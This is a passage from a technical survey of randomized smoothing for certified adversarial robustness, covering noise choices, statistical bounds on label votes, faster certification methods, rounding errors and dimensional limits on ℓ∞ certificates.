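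Lee and colleagues also measured how much robustness a certificate based on label totals misses, by trying every possible change of one or two pixels on the digits. For one pixel, the certificate covered 92.1% of the digits, and the exhaustive search found that 95.4% were safe. For two pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%, so about one digit in seven was safe but had no certificate. In a separate test with decision trees that predict a property of molecules, they used the structure of the trees to compute the exact worst-case probability. It differed from the bound for arbitrary classifiers by 0.36 on average for one changed feature and by 0.40 for two. A certifier with only label totals cannot close these large gaps, because the bound is already the best possible for an unknown classifier.

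The calculation can be slow. An image with d numbers can have up to (d + 1)² regions, and some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Lee and colleagues used very large exact integers. On ImageNet this took about four days for each noise setting and each number of changes. But the result depends only on the noise and the size of the image, so a certifier can reuse it for any model.

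### Uniform noise and the ℓ1 norm

The argument is simpler with uniform noise, which adds to each number a random amount between −γ and γ. The noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2γ, and moving x moves the cube. The two cubes have the same density, so the ratio of new to old is 1 where they overlap and 0 in the part of the old cube that the new one doesn't cover. The worst classifier puts as much blue as possible in that part, so the share of blue falls by exactly the share of the old cube that the new one doesn't cover.

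If the attacker changes the coordinates by amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, this share is at most (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + …)/(2γ), which is the ℓ1 norm divided by 2γ. Changing a single coordinate reaches this maximum. The share of blue therefore stays above one half if the ℓ1 norm is less than

R₁ = γ(2p_A − 1)

Knowing the runner-up's probability also helps here. That probability can rise by at most as much as blue's can fall, so the radius becomes γ(p_A − p_B). *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) also uses the runner-up's probability with uniform noise, and treats one minus the top probability as a more pessimistic substitute.

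Lee and colleagues presented uniform noise as a warm-up example and called its radius inadequate because it can never exceed γ. But *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* later described certificates from uniform noise as the best ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet before its own.

Whether uniform noise gives the largest certified ℓ1 radius depends on p_A. The table lists the radii for three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 per coordinate. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives a radius of −b ln(2(1 − p_A)), where b is its scale.

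| Noise | p_A = 0.8 | p_A = 0.95 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Laplace | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.38 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close and the smallest when it is nearly unanimous. This comparison holds p_A fixed, but a real model's p_A changes with the noise. A network may handle one kind of noise better than another, or tolerate it at a larger γ.

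*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) explains the first column. Among all shapes of the same volume, the Wulff crystal loses the least when an attacker shifts it slightly. Its form depends on the set of shifts the attacker may use. For the ℓ1 norm it is a cube, which is the shape of uniform noise. The optimality theorem covers only "hard" inputs, those with p_A near one half, but the paper reports that noise shaped like the Wulff crystal also works well in its experiments.

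### Putting a price on blue votes

The Neyman-Pearson argument needs the regions where the density ratio is low, which can be hard to describe for unusual noise. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by turning the search over classifiers into a search over one number.

They start from the same minimisation, over all functions with values between 0 and 1, but replace the requirement that blue has a share p_A of the old noise with a price λ. Write π₀ for the density of the old noise and π_δ for the density of the new. For every λ ≥ 0, the new share of blue is at least

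λp_A − ∫ max(0, λπ₀(z) − π_δ(z)) dz

The integral measures how far the distributions π₀ and π_δ differ. Only points where π_δ/π₀ is below λ contribute to it, so λ acts as the cutoff in the Neyman-Pearson lemma. To certify a whole ball, the certifier takes the largest value of the integral over all shifts δ in the ball, then looks for the λ that gives the best bound.

A poorly chosen multiplier λ still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. With p_A = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and a Gaussian shift of 0.42, the best λ is about 1.43 and the bound is one half, as before. At λ = 1 the bound is 0.47, so a certifier using that value would certify a slightly smaller radius. For the cases they study, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best λ gives a tight bound, and they recover the known radii for Gaussian and Laplace noise.

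The bound also implies a trade-off in the choice of noise. Noise concentrated near x keeps p_A high, because f receives nearly clean inputs, but moving x then quickly reduces the overlap between the old and new noise distributions. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the best possible for Gaussian noise, but other noise may do better. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have length close to σ√d, so hardly any noisy copies lie near x. Zhang and colleagues multiply the Gaussian density by ‖z‖₂^(−k), which concentrates the noise closer to x, and report better certificates than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

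Dvijotham and colleagues took a more general approach in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020). An f-divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another by averaging a convex function f of their density ratio. As *CRFL* (2021) restates the method, the certifier scores each noisy copy +1 if it gets the top label, −1 if it gets a particular rival label and 0 otherwise. The top label beats that rival if the average score is positive. The certifier then looks for the lowest average score under any distribution whose divergence from the original noise is at most some limit, and repeats this for each rival.

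This enlarges the problem, because the distributions within the limit include shifted clouds and many others. But the resulting optimisation problem is convex, so standard software can solve it reliably. Dvijotham and colleagues call the task information-limited certification when the certifier knows only the label probabilities, which is the hard-label case.

How much the enlargement costs depends on the divergence. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the most familiar one, equals r²/(2σ²) for two Gaussian clouds at distance r. If blue starts with a share p_A, its share can fall to one half only when the divergence reaches −½ ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)), which gives a radius of

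σ√(−ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)))

For p_A = 0.8 and σ = 0.5 this is 0.33, compared with 0.42 from the exact solution. A better choice of divergence can close the gap. The integral in Zhang and colleagues' bound is an f-divergence, up to a constant, and with the right λ it gives 0.42.

For plain Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm, the exact formula is simpler and gives a tighter bound than the divergence method. The divergence method is more useful for combining several kinds of noise. *CRFL* applies it to noise on a model's weights instead of its inputs. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) applies it to attackers who tamper with training data. According to that paper, divergences let the certifier analyse each component separately and combine the results automatically, which avoids a laborious new derivation by hand every time the noise or the attacker's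 powers change.

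## From a finite count of labels to a guarantee

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) uses the exact p_A, but a real certifier can only run f on n noisy copies of x and count the number k labelled blue. The natural estimate of p_A is k/n, but this is too high about half the time, and the radius is then too large. To get a guarantee, the certifier has to replace p_A with a number that almost never exceeds it.

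### The algorithm, line by line

Cohen and colleagues do this with a procedure called CERTIFY. In their experiments, the first sample has n₀ = 100 noisy copies, the second has n = 100,000, and the failure probability α is 0.001.

1. Send n₀ noisy copies of x to f and pick the most frequent label, say blue. This is a guess at the label g returns.
2. Put those answers aside and send n fresh noisy copies to f.
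3. Count the blue answers among the fresh ones. Call the count k.
4. Compute from k and n a lower limit on the probability of blue. The chance that this limit exceeds the true probability must be at most α.
5. If the limit is above one half, return blue and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

Step 4 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. If f returns blue with probability p on each noisy copy, independently, then k follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the smallest p that makes a count of k or more reasonably likely:

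lower limit = inf {p : P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α}

Suppose 99 of 100 copies are labeled blue. If p were 0.90, the probability of getting at least 99 blue labels would be about 0.0003. That is below 0.001, so the certifier rules out 0.90. If p were 0.92, the probability would be 0.0023, so 0.92 remains possible. The probability equals 0.001 when p is about 0.911, which is the lower limit.

A wrong guess in step 1 usually leaves the certifier without a certificate, but it doesn't make a false one more likely. If the first sample picks red although blue is ahead, red will almost never get enough of the fresh votes, so the procedure abstains. With p_A = 0.6 and a single rival label, the first sample picks the wrong label in about 2% of runs.

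Step 2 uses a fresh sample because the winning label's share of the votes in a sample tends to exceed its true probability. Suppose blue and red each have a probability of exactly one half on some input, so no certificate is valid. If the certifier picks blue before counting, blue passes step 5 with a probability of at most 0.001. If it counts first and then picks whichever label is ahead, either label could pass by chance, and the probability of a false certificate can reach 0.002. Fresh votes avoid this bias because they are independent of the guess.

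### What the failure probability covers

For any model and input, a run of CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α, taken over the random noise in the run. The probability that an issued certificate is false can be much higher. On 10,000 inputs where blue and red tie, CERTIFY would abstain nearly every time and issue about ten certificates at most, all of them false.

The limit also applies to one run on one input. Over a test set of 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates may be as high as ten. A certifier who wants at most a 0.1% chance of any false certificate in the set can divide α by 10,000. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can support then falls only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Repeating the procedure on an input until it passes would break the guarantee, because each run has its own chance of error.

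α also does not cover mistakes in the set-up. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the model's output must not depend on earlier inputs and outputs. If an operator replaces the model halfway through the 100,000 queries, the vote counts mix the outputs of two models and describe neither.

Because the certificate concerns g, predictions must also come from g, which again requires sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, PREDICT, compares the counts of the two leading labels and returns the more frequent one only if a fair coin would rarely produce such an uneven split. On ImageNet with 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and PREDICT abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's label, but can move the input to where two labels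 nearly tie, so that PREDICT often abstains.

### How much radius the votes buy

Suppose 99% of the votes are blue and α is 0.001. Plugging 0.99 straight into the formula would give a radius of 2.33σ, but with no guarantee. With 1,000 votes, 990 of them blue, the lower limit is 0.976 and the certified radius is 1.98σ, or 85% of the plug-in value. With 100,000 votes, the radius is 2.29σ, or 98% of the plug-in value. Using a hundred times as many queries increases the certified radius by about 16%.

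| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p_A if 99% are blue | Radius if 99% are blue | Radius if all are blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.911 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.976 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.987 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
| Exact probability | 0.990 | 2.33σ | unlimited |

Extra votes also help when the majority is narrow. To get any certificate, blue needs 66% of 100 votes, 55% of 1,000, or about 50.5% of 100,000.

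The last column of the table has a simple derivation. If the true probability of blue is p, all n votes are blue with probability pⁿ. The Clopper-Pearson bound rules out every p for which pⁿ is α or less, so the lower limit after a unanimous vote is α^(1/n), and the radius is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, a unanimous vote gives a lower limit of 0.999931 and a radius of 3.81σ. A unanimous vote is the best possible result, so no input can get a larger radius from this many samples, even if f returns blue everywhere and g therefore never changes its label.

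A better formula for the lower limit wouldn't remove this ceiling. Suppose a certifier claimed a higher limit L after a unanimous vote. If a model's true p lay between α^(1/n) and L, the vote would be unanimous, and the claim therefore false, with probability above α.

At a fixed σ, raising the ceiling takes many more queries. By the formula, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes (Cohen and colleagues give the rough figure of 100,000), and 5σ takes about 24 million. Raising σ takes fewer queries but makes the images harder to classify. In a CIFAR-10 test by Voráček and Hein, a network with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 47% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1, which lies above its ceiling of 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the certified accuracy at radius 1 was 34%.

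A certifier can gain a little by randomizing the bound itself. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that the Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative because a sample of n votes has only n + 1 possible counts. With 100 votes, for example, it never rules out any p above 0.933. His version draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and multiplies the probability of getting exactly k votes by W. This bound is wrong with probability exactly α, and he proves that no valid bound is tighter.

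With 100,000 unanimous votes and W = 0.5, the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. But if W falls below α, which happens about once in a thousand runs, the lower bound on p is 1 and the radius is unlimited. The stated failure probability allows for such draws, but few users would want to rely on the resulting certificate.

### The price of bounding several labels

CERTIFY pools all labels other than blue. To use the runner-up's own probability p_B instead, the certifier needs an upper bound on the probability of every other label, because the second most common label in the sample may not be the true runner-up. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α among the bounds. With 1,000 labels, each bound may fail with probability one in a million, so the chance that any of them fails is still at most 0.001. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized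 Smoothing* (2025) offers the same correction for models that return scores.

The extra caution reduces the radius most when only two labels get votes. If 99% of the votes are blue and the rest are red, the radius from 1,000 votes falls from 1.98σ to 1.82σ. With 100,000 votes, the loss is only 0.02σ. If blue gets 60% of 100,000 votes and four other labels get 10% each, the separate bounds give 0.75σ, while pooling the other labels gives 0.24σ. The separate bounds are therefore worth using when the votes are scattered and the sample is large. The certifier has to choose the method before seeing the votes, or divide α between the two methods as well.

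### Fewer queries for each input

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one 2018 graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at this rate takes over 1,500 processor-hours. Two approaches use fewer queries while keeping a guarantee for each input.

Sequential testing suits users who need a yes or no at one chosen radius r. The answer is yes if p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ), which is 0.69 for r = 0.5 and σ = 1. If the classifier labels the first 30 copies blue, another 99,970 queries are unnecessary. But the certifier can't recompute the Clopper-Pearson bound after each vote and stop once it exceeds the threshold, because each check adds another chance of error.

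Voráček solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for p_A after each vote, and with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain p_A. The certifier may therefore stop at any time. One way to build such a sequence is to recompute the bound only when the number of votes reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) after 2ᵏ votes. These probabilities add up to α.

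His other construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value p, a gambler bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true probability. If p is correct, she has at most one chance in a thousand of ever multiplying her money by a thousand. Once her money has grown that much, the certifier discards p. Twenty-five blue votes in a row are enough for the threshold of 0.69. A certifier who had fixed the sample size in advance would need 19, so the freedom to continue sampling takes six more votes.

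On CIFAR-10, the betting method, which needs only labels, decided whether images were robust at radius 0.5 after 531 queries on average, and at radius 2 after 2,130. An earlier scheme, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976 and 4,623. The reduction in queries depends on how far p_A is from the threshold. When p_A is close to it, the number of queries grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Estimating p_A to within an interval of width 0.01 took about 200,000 queries per image, more than the usual fixed sample.

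Another way to save queries is to accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, work out how much radius a small sample gives up. They estimate that the average radius from n samples, as a share of the radius from unlimited samples, is about

1 − 1.64z/√n

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. This gives 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 98% for 100,000. The inputs with 99% blue votes in the table do slightly better or equally well, at 58%, 85% and 98%. The derivation uses a normal approximation and assumes that most inputs have a p_A between 0.7 and 1. It is therefore a rule for planning the sample size, while the certificate for each input still comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound.

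Seferis and colleagues tested the rule on LLaVA 1.6, a model that gives text answers to questions about images. They kept a harmful request fixed, added noise to the accompanying image, and had a second language model label each answer as harmful or harmless. With 100 noisy copies of the image, the average radius was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half the radius from 10,000. Certification on four large processors took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000.

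The certifier again needs only labels, but they come from the pair of models, so the certificate applies to the pair. The paper also argues that the bound remains valid for the first model's answers as long as the second model mislabels fewer than half of them. Its proof assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely. If 40% of the answers were harmful and the second model labeled everything harmless, it would mislabel only 40% of the answers, but the count would be 100% harmless. The printed algorithm also uses the same sample to choose the label and count it, which a certifier can correct by halving α when there are two labels.

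### Guarantees that hold on average over inputs

CERTIFY needs a fresh set of queries for every new image. RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, makes most of its queries in a preparation phase. They send noisy copies of each image in a training set to f and record how often f returns each label. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these frequencies from the clean image alone.

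The surrogate's predictions may be too high, so a calibration step corrects them:

1. Take images that played no part in the training, drawn from the same source as the future inputs.
2. For each one, compute a Clopper-Pearson lower limit for the surrogate's chosen label by sampling f as usual.
3. Record by how much the surrogate's predicted probability exceeds this limit.
4. Choose an offset that is at least as large as nearly all of these excesses.
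5. For a new image, subtract the offset from the predicted probability and put the result into the radius formula.

If the calibration images and the new image are drawn independently from the same distribution, the corrected probability is a valid lower limit with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β allows for sampling error and γ for images on which the surrogate overestimates by an unusually large amount. This guarantee holds on average over images, so RRISE could be wrong every time on some rare kind of image, whereas CERTIFY limits the chance of error for every input. A deliberately altered image may also fall outside the distribution that the calibration covers.

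The guarantee has another gap when someone attacks the deployed system. The certified ball is a region where g keeps its label, but the system answers with the surrogate's label. An attacker who changes the image might change the surrogate's answer even though g's stays the same.

Park and colleagues report certified accuracies within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, using one run of the surrogate instead of up to 10,000 queries. The preparation takes more work than it saves until roughly 100,000 images have been processed. The offset also puts a new limit on the radius, because the predicted probability is at most 1. With an offset of 0.05, no radius can exceed 1.64σ.

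As published, RRISE needs more than labels because its surrogate starts as a copy of f, including its weights. But the calibration argument doesn't depend on this. A certifier with only label access could train a separate network on the same counts and calibrate it the same way, though that network might predict less accurately and need a larger offset.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* deals with altered inputs explicitly. It replaces the certificate with a test that needs little computation, such as checking whether the model's top score exceeds a threshold, and raises the threshold until false approvals are rare enough. A false approval occurs when the test accepts an altered input whose label differs from the original's. The proof applies smoothing to the rate of false approvals, so the limit calibrated on clean inputs also holds after an attack within the stated radius.

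In its ImageNet experiment, the radius was 0.14, σ was 0.5 and the permitted rate of false approvals was 5%. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of the images with 2,000 model runs each. The single-run test approved 56.1%, using another 50 runs per image to choose the label. When the system used ordinary smoothing only for images the single-run test rejected, it approved 72.4% with an average of 829 runs per image.

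The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all inputs, approved or not. Since the quick test approves 56% of inputs, up to about 9% of its approvals could be false without violating the guarantee, and all of these could belong to one class. The method requires a score for each class, but the "model" can be a vote over noisy copies. A certifier with only labels could therefore use vote shares as scores, though computing them would take several queries.

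### Replacing the sample with an approximation

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most model runs by calculating how noise would spread through the network. They treat the network up to its last layer as approximately linear around x, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the class scores. They convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. They draw samples from it, count how often the leading class has the highest probability, and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to this count.

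This method needs the network's scores, its internal features and their derivatives, and the weights of the last layer, so it cannot work from labels alone. Lin and colleagues report that it reduces the computation needed for certification by nearly an order of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

The paper describes the guarantee as formal and meant to hold for each input. But the Clopper-Pearson step covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not any difference between that distribution and the labels f would return under noise. The linear approximation is accurate for small noise, whereas a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28 at σ = 0.5.

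Lin and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, which would be surprising if both methods certified the same g. With tens of thousands of votes, the ordinary lower limit is already close to p_A for most inputs, so a much larger radius has to come from the approximation rather than from a smaller sampling error. A certifier would want to check the approximation against real votes before relying on it.

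### Rounding errors and their repair

Rounding in computer arithmetic also affects certificates from sampling. When a program adds noise to an image, it rounds each sum, so the noisy copies are not exactly Gaussian. Because the rounding depends on the image, the noisy copies of two neighbouring images may overlap less than the theorem assumes, and the computed radius can be too large even if every label count is correct. Taking more samples doesn't correct this error, and α doesn't account for it.

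Voráček and Hein repair the procedure for images, whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. They round every noisy value to a whole number before f receives it, and treat the rounding as part of the model. The theorem still applies because it holds for any model. Rounding alone would leave errors in the program that generates the Gaussian noise, so they draw whole-number noise directly instead. They compute the probability of each possible whole number in advance, with high-precision arithmetic. To draw a noise value, the program picks a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding whole number.

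The only remaining assumption is a source of fair random bits. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the chance that any value deviates from the intended distribution is below 0.000004. Because the method changes only the inputs, a label-only certifier can use it without help from the model's operator, as long as the model accepts the rounded images.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points at every radius and noise level tested. Drawing new noise for every image raised the time per image from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds, but reusing one set of noise for all images brought it back to 9.9. Reusing noise keeps each certificate's failure probability at most α and doesn't change the expected number of false certificates. However, the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise can produce false certificates for many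 images at once.

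## Where label probabilities at one input run out

Two base classifiers with p_A = 0.8 get the same certified ball, of radius 0.84σ, even if one has a flat boundary at that distance and the other returns blue in a large ball around x and red outside it. The region where the smoothed classifier actually returns blue is a whole half-space in the first case and a ball far larger than the certified one in the second.

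The loss can be largest in the ℓ∞ norm. If the flat boundary depends on a single pixel value, so that f returns red once that value passes a limit, an attacker who may change every value by r gets only r closer to the boundary. The true ℓ∞ radius is then 0.84σ, but the certified ball contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 0.84σ/√3072, or 0.015σ, which is 55 times smaller. If the boundary is instead tilted so that all 3,072 values count equally, changing each value by r moves the image √3072 · r towards the boundary, and the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.015σ. Both boundaries give the same p_A, so a certifier who knows only p_A has to assume the worse one.

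### How the radius shrinks with the size of the image

The ℓp norm of a perturbation is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. For p of 2 or more, an ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓp ball of radius

R · d^(1/p − 1/2)

and no larger one. For the ℓ∞ norm 1/p is zero, so the radius is R/√d. The table converts an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Image | Numbers per image (d) | ℓ4 radius | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ∞ radius in grey levels |
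|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.189 | 0.036 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.134 | 0.018 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.051 | 0.0026 | 0.66 |

Attacks that change each value by up to 8 or 16 grey levels are the usual test in computer vision, according to Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 12.2 to cover 8-level attacks on an ImageNet image, about twelve times the radius Gaussian smoothing typically certifies on ImageNet.

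In February 2020, three groups published theorems showing that replacing Gaussian noise mostly does not remove this limit on label counting in ℓp norms with p above 2. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other noise would give equally natural guarantees in other norms, and uniform noise did so for ℓ1.

### Why other noise doesn't help much

A half-space once more supplies the bad classifier. The following short argument gives usable constants.

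1. Take any noise distribution that is symmetric about zero, and let σ be its root-mean-square size per pixel value. The noise on different pixels may be correlated.
2. Consider the diagonal directions, in which every coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d. Averaged over all choices of sign, the variance of the noise along a diagonal is σ², so at least one diagonal has a variance of σ² or less.
3. Put a flat boundary across that diagonal, at the distance t that leaves a share p_A of the noise on x's side. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far above its mean, gives t ≤ σ√(p_A/(1 − p_A)).
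4. An attacker who changes every value by r, with matching signs, moves the noise √d · r along the diagonal. Once √d · r exceeds t, at most half of the noise is still on the blue side.

A certificate that uses only p_A therefore cannot have an ℓ∞ radius above σ√(p_A/(1 − p_A))/√d. At p_A = 0.8 this limit is 2σ/√d. Gaussian noise achieves 0.84σ/√d, so other noise could improve on it by at most a factor of 2.4. For other ℓp norms with p > 2, the same steps give a factor of d^(1/p − 1/2) in place of 1/√d.

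The next table inverts the bound to give the σ needed to certify 8 grey levels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a σ of 1 equals the whole range from black to white.

| | CIFAR-10, p_A = 0.8 | CIFAR-10, p_A = 0.99 | ImageNet, p_A = 0.8 | ImageNet, p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any symmetric noise, at least | 0.87 | 0.17 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.1 | 0.75 | 14.5 | 5.2 |

### What the published theorems assume

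The three 2020 theorems cover different kinds of noise. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider noise drawn independently for each pixel value from one distribution. For a large class of such distributions, they prove that the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls at the rate 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, correlated or not, as long as it is the same at every input. They require a guarantee for every base classifier, random ones included: wherever the top label leads the runner-up by more than a gap τ, g must keep its label within an ℓp radius r. Their first lemma says that the noise and a copy of it shifted by any allowed perturbation can then differ by at most τ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event.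 From this they derive a minimum for the average squared noise per value:

r² d^(1 − 2/p)(1 − τ)/(800τ²)

For the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum grows in proportion to d. It also applies, up to a constant, to each of at least 99% of the pixel values, so the noise can't be concentrated in a few pixels. But the constant 800 makes the formula weak at realistic image sizes. For a perturbation of 8 grey levels on an ImageNet picture, with τ = 0.6 (p_A = 0.8 with two labels), it requires only σ ≥ 0.45, a noise level that people already use. The theorem shows how the minimum grows, but the figure of 6.1 in the table is more useful for planning.

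The theorem in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* is the most general, because the noise may change from input to input. It applies to smoothing schemes that are useful, which means they meet two conditions. First, if a two-label classifier's smoothed probability for one label is at least ½ + s at x, it must stay at or above ½ at every input within distance r. Second, for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier must have smoothed probabilities that differ by at least a. If s/a is below a fixed constant, then r is at most a constant for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and at most of order d^(1/p − 1/2) for ℓp norms with p above 2. Gaussian noise reaches these rates.

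The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to distributions. If d perturbations each change a different pixel value by 1, with random signs, their sum still has ℓ∞ norm 1. In total variation distance between distributions, a signed sum of d comparable steps is typically at least about √d times as long as one step. Any map from one space to the other must therefore distort distances by a factor of about √d, which limits the radius.

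*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative results to the ℓ2 norm, for noise symmetric about the origin, with a limit that scales as 1/√d. The half-space argument shows why this is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' radius, which doesn't depend on d. For the ℓ2 norm, it gives a limit of √(p_A/(1 − p_A)) times the root-mean-square length of the whole noise vector, divided by √d. If that length is fixed, the limit falls as d grows. But Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a length of about σ√d, which cancels the division by √d.

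### Does more noise mean a useless classifier?

Blum and colleagues conclude that the required noise will eventually swamp the useful information in an image. The theorem about the size of the noise doesn't establish this, because the information may grow as well.

Suppose someone doubles an image's resolution by replacing each pixel with four copies of itself. This makes d four times as large, so Gaussian noise has to be twice as large to certify the same ℓ∞ radius. But a classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise again and leaves p_A unchanged. The definition of useful smoothing excludes this case only because, in the ℓ∞ norm, two images that differ by 1 in a single pixel value count as far apart and have to stay distinguishable. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* presents this requirement as very mild, since any base classifier may do the distinguishing,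 but it is a strong requirement for photographs because a single pixel hardly ever decides the class.

Real pictures do contain much of this repetition, but the argument doesn't make ℓ∞ certification workable for them. Averaging a 224 by 224 picture in 7 by 7 blocks produces a 32 by 32 picture and reduces σ from 14.5 to 2.1. This is the same σ as for CIFAR-10, and it is still twice the range from black to white. At either resolution, the difficulty comes from requiring a certified radius of 8 grey levels at p_A = 0.8.

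Some researchers respond by smoothing in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) removes directions in which the data hardly varies before adding noise, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths twice in lower-dimensional spaces. Both methods change the classifier being certified. *Projected Randomized Smoothing* also cites work showing that noise adapted to the input suffers from high dimension too. The remaining option is to leave g unchanged and learn more about it.

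### Keeping every function that fits the facts

Mohapatra and colleagues rewrite certification so that it can use any number of measured facts about g at x. A fact might be the probability of blue, its slope in some direction, or its curvature. Let h range over all smoothed classifiers that f could have produced, and let S(h) be the set of perturbations that leave h's label at x unchanged. The certified region is

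⋂ { S(h) : h agrees with g on every measured fact }

The real g is one of these candidates, so a perturbation that is safe for all of them is safe for g. Each new fact can only remove candidates, so the region of perturbations that are safe for all the remaining ones grows or stays the same.

Measuring how fast the label probabilities change at x can tell apart the two classifiers at the start of this section. When p_A = 0.8, the probability of blue can change at x by at most 0.28 per σ of distance, and only a flat boundary makes it change that fast. If a certifier measures exactly this slope, only one classifier fits, and the certified region is the whole half-space instead of a ball. Mohapatra and colleagues prove this for every two-label classifier with a flat boundary. For the classifier with red all around, the slope at x is zero, which rules out every flat boundary.

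The guarantee that a region never shrinks holds for exact facts. A certifier who estimates two facts from samples has to divide the failure probability α between them, but the effect is very small. Halving α from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers the largest radius that 100,000 votes can support from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

### The lemma that finds the worst candidate

Although there are infinitely many candidates, the certifier needs only the worst one for each perturbation δ. As before, Mohapatra and colleagues pool all labels other than blue. They look for the smallest probability of blue at x + δ among all candidates, and δ is in the certified region if this minimum is above one half.

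The generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma, which they take from a 1952 paper by Herman Chernoff and Henry Scheffé, solves the problem. Let f(z) be the share of blue answers at the point z, between 0 and 1, and let q₀ be the density of the noise around x + δ. Suppose every measured fact has the form ∫ f(z)qᵢ(z) dz for some known function qᵢ. Choose numbers k₁, …, k_m and define a classifier f₀ that returns

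- blue where q₀(z) < k₁q₁(z) + … + k_m q_m(z)
- another label where q₀(z) is larger
- either one where the two sides are equal.

If f₀ matches all the measured facts, then no other classifier that matches them has a lower probability of blue at x + δ.

The proof starts from the product (f − f₀)(q₀ − Σkᵢqᵢ), which is nonnegative at every z. Where the second factor is negative, f₀ is 1, so f can't be larger. Where it is positive, f₀ is 0, so f can't be smaller. The integral of the product is therefore nonnegative too. Because f and f₀ match the same facts, ∫fqᵢ = ∫f₀qᵢ for each i, so the terms with kᵢ cancel, which leaves ∫fq₀ ≥ ∫f₀q₀.

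When p_A is the only fact, q₁ is the density of the noise around x, k₁ is the cutoff on the density ratio, and f₀ is the familiar half-space. Derivatives of g also fit the lemma, because only the noise density in the formula for g depends on x, so each derivative is an integral of f against a derivative of that density. Double sampling uses label shares under a second noise distribution, which also have the required form. Where kᵢ is positive, a lower bound on the fact is enough, so the certifier can use estimates.

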